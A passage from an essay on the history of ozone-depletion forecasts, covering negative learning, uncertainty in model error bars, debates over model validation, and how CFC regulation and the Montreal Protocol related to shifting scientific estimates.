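Lostier and colleagues estimated ozone loss by using HCl coverage as a stand-in for the rate of the chlorine nitrate reaction. They also worked with dry powders at 23°C. Gases generally stick better to cold surfaces, so the coverage in the stratosphere could be quite different. The ranking of the minerals is more likely to hold there than the size of the difference between them. Three of the six scientists work for Stardust Labs, a company that develops particles for this purpose, which is another reason to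 repeat the measurement elsewhere.

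## What scientists, philosophers and policymakers have concluded from the episode

In January 1981, three months after the aircraft forecast had changed sign for the second time, Johnston told a symposium in Toronto that the reversals might look like a "comedy of errors" but really showed a dedicated group of scientists working through a complex problem. He expected firm predictions about nitrogen oxides within another ten years.

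Johnston's best evidence came from research on the natural ozone layer. Measurements had refuted Chapman's and Hunt's assumptions and confirmed Crutzen's. Johnston saw this as the scientific method working normally. He also noted that the result hardly depended on models, because instruments had measured the gases themselves.

Nobody could check the forecasts against measurements of a stratosphere with a large supersonic fleet in it, so errors in a model's chemistry directly affected its results. Johnston admitted that the field was still immature and that chemists lacked a complete list of the important reactions. An estimate of ten years proved too optimistic, because a reaction on sulfuric acid droplets changed the aircraft forecast again in the 1990s.

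Johnston also distinguished between using science to argue that a possible danger deserves study and using it to claim proof of harm or safety. Harrison's 1970 forecast for water vapor was far too high, but it was still a good reason to investigate, given what scientists then believed about ozone loss. According to Johnston, nobody could prove in either 1970 or 1981 that a large fleet would be safe or unsafe.

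In *Learning about ozone depletion*, Crutzen and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer (2008) re-examined the chemistry of ozone to show how scientific learning can mislead policymakers, even in a case that people usually cite for the good influence of science on policy. They see a particular risk when scientists combine limited observations with simplified models of a complex system.

Johnston could be right about the research, and Crutzen and Oppenheimer could be right about its use. Johnston judged the field by its progress over decades, but a government has to use the figure available when it decides. Johnston recognized this, pointing out that the aircraft program's report to Congress reflected what scientists knew in 1974 because it was due that year.

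### Negative learning

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008) called this problem negative learning, in which new information moves scientific belief away from what later proves correct. They describe how it happened with ozone in their *Electronic Supplementary Material*. Laboratory work reduced uncertainty about reactions between gases, while scientists assumed that reactions on surfaces were too slow to matter. The forecasts therefore looked more reliable even though they lacked part of the chemistry.

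The term fits the ozone case only in part. The Academy's estimate fell from 16.5 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984 largely because laboratories had corrected a real error in the hydroxyl chemistry, and no one can now check which figure was closer to the truth. But the general view of the danger did move the wrong way. Officials watched the forecast shrink while spring ozone over Antarctica was collapsing.

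Oppenheimer and colleagues found similar cases elsewhere. During the US baby boom, demographers drew wrong conclusions about the long-term trend in fertility from a temporary rise. In the mid-1970s, even the most conservative outlook from the US Atomic Energy Commission overestimated the country's nuclear capacity in 2000 by more than a factor of 8.

To study the effect in isolation, they simulated it with DICE, a model that links the world economy to the climate. The simulated analyst learns by Bayes' theorem, which gives a rule for revising beliefs about an unknown number θ when data x arrive:

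f(θ | x) = f(x | θ) f(θ) / f(x).

Here f(θ) is the probability the analyst gives to each value of θ before seeing the data, and f(θ | x) is the probability afterward. f(x | θ) is how likely the data would be if θ were the true value, and f(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The analyst needs a model to calculate f(x | θ). If the model omits a process, the formula still gives a result, but the resulting belief can be wrong.

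In this simulation, θ is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The data are global temperatures for each decade from 2000 to 2040. The simulated world also contains a feedback that the analyst does not know about. Once warming passes 1°C, the true heating effect of greenhouse gases becomes

F*(t) = F(t) + α F*(t−1),

where F is the heating effect in the analyst's model and t counts decades. With α = 0.3 and a constant F, the true heating levels off at F/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 times F.

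The analyst sees more warming than expected and attributes it to a high climate sensitivity, the only explanation the model allows. When the true sensitivity was 1.5, 3 or 5 degrees, the analyst's range narrowed around a value that was too high.

An overestimate does not cancel out the missing feedback, because the two affect temperature differently over time. With a true sensitivity of 3 degrees, forecasts made in 2040 were too low, and the shortfall grew over the forecast period. Oppenheimer and colleagues also compared century-long forecasts made in 2000, 2040 and 2080. The later forecasts had larger errors, even though they used decades of extra data.

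Simulated governments then used these beliefs to choose how much to cut emissions, and learned the truth only in 2100. They cut too little, at an expected cost of $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars. With α = −0.5, the hidden feedback weakened the warming and governments cut too much, but the expected cost was only about $10 billion.

These results depend on the assumption that the analyst cannot question the model before 2100, but ozone scientists could question theirs. By 1980 Johnston had noticed that the models contained too much nitric acid, and he correctly suspected that the hydroxyl chemistry was the cause. The simulation therefore shows that more data can make forecasts worse when an analyst rules out the missing process from the start, but not how often this happens.

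### An invented example

A simpler, invented example shows the same effect. An analyst forecasts an ozone loss of 10 ± 6 percent, where 6 is the standard deviation of a bell curve. Laboratories then measure the reaction rates more accurately, and the analyst revises the forecast to 3 ± 1 percent. The new rates are all correct, but the model omits a process that raises the true loss to 8 percent.

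The first forecast was wrong by 2 percentage points and the second by 5, and the second forecast's narrower error bar makes its error much more serious. The chance of losing at least 8 percent of the ozone was 63 percent under the first forecast but about 1 in 3.5 million under the second, because 8 percent was five standard deviations above the second forecast's central estimate.

Suppose the analyst instead reserves a probability p for the model being incomplete, and in that case falls back on the old forecast of 10 ± 6. The chance of losing at least 8 percent becomes

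(1 − p) × 0.0000003 + p × 0.63.

Different reserves give these results:

| Probability reserved for an incomplete model | Mean forecast and standard deviation (%) | Chance of a loss of at least 8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 5% | 3.4 ± 2.3 | 3% |
| 20% | 4.4 ± 4.0 | 13% |
| 50% | 6.5 ± 5.5 | 32% |

With a 20 percent reserve, the most likely loss is still about 3 percent, but a planner can no longer ignore a possible loss of 8 percent.

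The reserve also changes how the analyst responds to surprising evidence. Suppose instruments later measure a loss of 8 ± 1 percent. An analyst with no reserve has to average the forecast and the measurement, which are equally precise, and gets 5.5 ± 0.7 percent, still more than three standard deviations from the truth. An analyst who had reserved a 20 percent probability that the model was incomplete would raise it to about 97 percent and estimate the loss at 8.0 ± 1.1 percent.

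This example makes the reserve look especially good, because the old forecast happened to be near the truth. An analyst has to choose both the reserve and the fallback without knowing the answer. A reserve also does not always make the outlook more alarming. In 1979, when the Academy forecast a 16.5 percent loss, a reserve would have made very small losses look more likely too, and the estimates soon fell to that level.

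### Overconfidence in physics

Past errors are one guide to how wide an error bar should be. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff examined published error estimates for quantities such as the speed of light. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7 percent were off by more than their 98 percent ranges allowed, compared with the 2 percent expected. In seven other sets of measurements, that share ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

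Physicists were thus overconfident even when measuring a single constant. An ozone forecast combined dozens of measured rates with assumptions about air motion and a list of reactions that might be incomplete. Its error bars were unlikely to be more reliable than those in particle physics, and the ranges published in 1979 failed within two years.

In 1994 the risk analyst Alexander Shlyakhter explored using the record of errors in physics to correct for overconfidence about environmental risks. His method treats the stated standard deviation as uncertain too, which makes large errors much more likely than a bell curve does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stated standard deviation is right four times out of five and a third of the true value the rest of the time. The chance of an error larger than two stated standard deviations then rises from 5 percent to 14 percent. The chance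 of an error larger than five stated standard deviations, like the one in the ozone example above, rises from less than one in a million to about one in 50.

The correction works only if past errors are a fair guide to new ones. A record of errors from particle physics may not suit a model of the atmosphere, and in 1979 ozone forecasters had only a few years of their own revisions to learn from. Wider error bars also don't show which process is missing, so they would have given a government reason to be less sure of the forecast without leading chemists to study reactions on ice.

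### What agreement with observations can show

Forecasters often defended their models by showing that the models' results matched measurements. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that no amount of such agreement can prove a model of nature true.

They argue, partly on logical grounds, that a model can correctly predict the amount of ozone that instruments find and still be wrong, because a different model could predict the same amount. Hunt's scheme and Crutzen's, for example, could both account for the observed ozone column. Concluding from such a match that a model is right is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent.

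The other part is that the stratosphere is an open system, unlike a proof in arithmetic, which is a closed system where everything that affects the result is known. Sunlight, volcanic gases and air from below keep entering the stratosphere, and scientists can observe only some of what goes on there. A modeler can therefore never be certain that a good match with observations does not come from errors that cancel, as they once did in Chapman's scheme.

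Oreskes and colleagues accept that agreement with observations can partly confirm a model and that scientists can judge one model to be better than another. They consider models most valuable as aids to research and think a model's predictions always remain open to question.

This argument applies equally to good and bad models, so it does not help anyone decide which ozone forecast to trust. Partial confirmation can also be very strong. The aircraft measurements of 1987 settled the practical question about the chlorine theory of the Antarctic hole, though they did not strictly prove the theory. Oreskes has not treated the argument as a reason to do without models. Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, call modeling a central and indispensable tool of the geosciences.

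Oppenheimer and colleagues use a more practical standard, functional truth, and cite the philosopher Maureen Christie's 2001 book on the ozone layer in support. Newton's physics is incomplete, but it is functionally true over a range of conditions, and scientists rarely test it there. By this standard, a prediction deserves trust if it applies a theory within the range where the theory has already passed its tests.

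This standard distinguishes between the ozone forecasts better than the general argument about verification does. The chemistry of reactions between gases was close to functionally true in the upper stratosphere, where every revised calculation still showed a loss near 40 kilometers. Nobody had shown that the same chemistry was sufficient in cold, dark polar air, and measurements of NO2 there had already conflicted with it. A global forecast combined both regions into one percentage.

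### The claim that did not change

Defenders of the forecasts can reply that the basic claim, that CFCs would deplete ozone, held throughout. Laboratory results repeatedly changed the size of the predicted effect, but from 1975 to 1985 every figure in the Livermore series for CFCs alone was a loss of ozone. Molina and Rowland had named the right pollutant in 1974, and ozone did decline.

The reply holds for CFCs but not for aircraft, whose forecast changed sign twice with much the same models and methods. Even for CFCs, a forecast that included other gases could show a gain in ozone. The claim was also correct partly for reasons the forecasters did not know, since the most severe losses involved reactions missing from the models.

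Deciding how to respond also required knowing the size of the change in ozone, not just its direction. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each 1 percent loss of ozone would cause 3 percent more cases of non-melanoma skin cancer. On that basis, a 2 percent loss would mean 6 percent more cases, and a 16.5 percent loss about 50 percent more. Reason's 1992 article disputed the agency's estimate and compared the extra ultraviolet light from a 5 percent loss to moving 60 miles south. Both arguments depended on the size of the predicted loss, which kept changing.

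### How decisions related to the numbers

If governments had simply followed the forecasts, they would have imposed the strictest limits around 1979. They did not:

| Period | Latest major forecast of eventual loss from CFCs (%) | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1978 | about 7 | United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| 1979–1981 | 16.5 | No further US limits |
| 1982–1984 | 5–9, then 2–4 | Many governments wait for more research |
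| March 1985 | 2–4 | Vienna Convention, a framework without binding limits |
| September 1987 | 5–9 | Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC production |

The spray-can ban was relatively easy. Consumers had already begun to boycott CFC sprays, and production had fallen sharply by 1976. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, notes that companies could offer roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans that used butane. He dates the ban to 1977, while Reason dates it to 1978.

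The law behind the ban also required little certainty. In 1977 Congress let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health or welfare. Richard Benedick, the treaty's chief US negotiator, explains in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the government did not have to prove either effect conclusively.

A low standard of this kind makes a decision less sensitive to unstable forecasts. A government that followed the Livermore forecasts and limited CFCs whenever the predicted loss exceeded 10 percent would have acted in 1975, lifted the limits in 1977, restored them in 1979 and lifted them again in 1981. With a threshold of 3 percent, it would have acted in 1975 and had no reason to reverse itself in the following decade.

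When the Academy more than doubled its forecast in 1979, the United States had already made the easiest cuts. The remaining uses, such as refrigeration and insulation, were harder to replace, and governments were unsure what substitutes would cost. Oppenheimer and colleagues add that the earlier limits had eased public concern, that industry opposed further regulation, and that several governments, especially the American one, were hostile to it. They also think the swings in the forecast made governments more reluctant to act.

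When the estimates later fell, industry used the drop to argue for delay. In 1981 the Chemical Manufacturers Association reported that models now gave an ozone loss of 5 to 7 percent, and concluded that governments could postpone regulatory decisions. But it warned in the same document that "further changes in either direction can be expected". The recent drop was a poor reason to wait if the forecast was as likely to rise as to fall.

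By 1986 much of American industry had changed its position. That September, a coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls, three months before formal negotiations began. Grundmann attributes the shift partly to the spray-can ban, which American producers thought gave their European competitors an unfair advantage. A treaty would impose similar limits on everyone. European producers had the same science but continued to resist controls, citing its uncertainties.

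Substitutes for CFCs also mattered. The policy scholar Roger Pielke reports in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* (2026) that the chemical company DuPont had identified a replacement refrigerant by 1976 and patented a way to make it by 1980. Grundmann stresses that five companies in four countries made most of the world's CFCs, and that substitutes became available at low cost. When a problem is this cheap to solve, a government does not need to know whether the eventual ozone loss will be 5 or 15 percent.

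Scholars disagree about how much the Antarctic ozone hole contributed to the treaty. Christie and Grundmann consider it a key factor, but Benedick does not. He recalls that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. According to Pielke, the EPA assumed for its proposed rule that CFCs had not caused the hole. These accounts are easier to reconcile if the hole created urgency without entering the official calculations, though that would be hard to prove.

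### Whether consensus came before the treaty

Benedick testified that the case for controls in 1987 rested on "unproven scientific theories". The models' predictions changed each time scientists refined them, and thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over middle latitudes. The United States and its allies in the talks judged it riskier to wait for better evidence than to act. But Benedick also called international scientific consensus essential to the treaty in the same testimony.

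A recent dispute centers on that apparent contradiction. The National Academies' *How Science Works* (2025), a chapter of a reference manual for US federal judges, uses CFCs as its main example of reliable science. It says that "science worked exactly as it ought" and that political action followed consensus unusually quickly.

Pielke argues that this account reverses the order of events, and that governments took significant steps while scientists still disagreed about the danger and their estimates of it were falling. The United States banned CFC sprays in the 1970s, and nations signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before the British team published its discovery of the ozone hole. The chapter puts that discovery eight years after Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper, but the correct interval is eleven years.

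Pielke's dates support his argument, but some of his numbers are wrong. He says the Academy forecast in 1976 a loss of 15 to 18 percent and then steadily lowered its estimates. But its 1976 figure was about 7 percent, and Jacobs reported in 1980 that the Academy had since doubled it. The range of 15 to 18 percent matches NASA's estimate from 1979. The spray-can ban therefore came before the highest forecast, and the steady decline began only after 1979. This weakens his claim that action coincided with falling estimates, but not his claim that action came before scientists agreed on the size of the loss.

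Much of the dispute is over what scientists had agreed on. By 1976 the federal task force and the Academy had both accepted that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and destroy some ozone, but scientists reached no stable agreement on the amount before the treaty. They were still testing explanations of the ozone hole when negotiators met in Montreal, and the first results of the 1987 flights came out about two weeks after the signing. The Ozone Trends Panel did not report the decline over the Northern Hemisphere until March 1988.

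Benedick's two statements are consistent if he meant agreement on the evidence and its limits. He credits the 1985 assessment, which involved about 150 scientists from several countries, with giving negotiators a common body of data and analysis. Grundmann doubts that agreement among scientists explains the outcome. The split between American and European producers supports his view, since both had access to the same assessment. The assessment may still have helped by leaving governments fewer facts to argue about, but one treaty is not enough to separate that effect from the influence of money and substitutes.

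Pielke also draws on the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, who argues that more research can prolong a political conflict by giving each side facts that support its position. This argument fits well with the period from 1979 to 1984, when opponents of regulation cited the falling estimates and supporters cited the remaining uncertainty. It fits less well with events after 1987, because the Antarctic measurements eliminated the main rival theories and the dispute among governments narrowed.

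The chapter's sequence of consensus followed by action better describes that later period. Benedick recalls that the Trends Panel's findings changed the ozone problem from a theory to an observed fact. The 1987 treaty had aimed only to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990, when the Antarctic results and the northern losses were known, 93 nations agreed to phase out most of that production by the same date.
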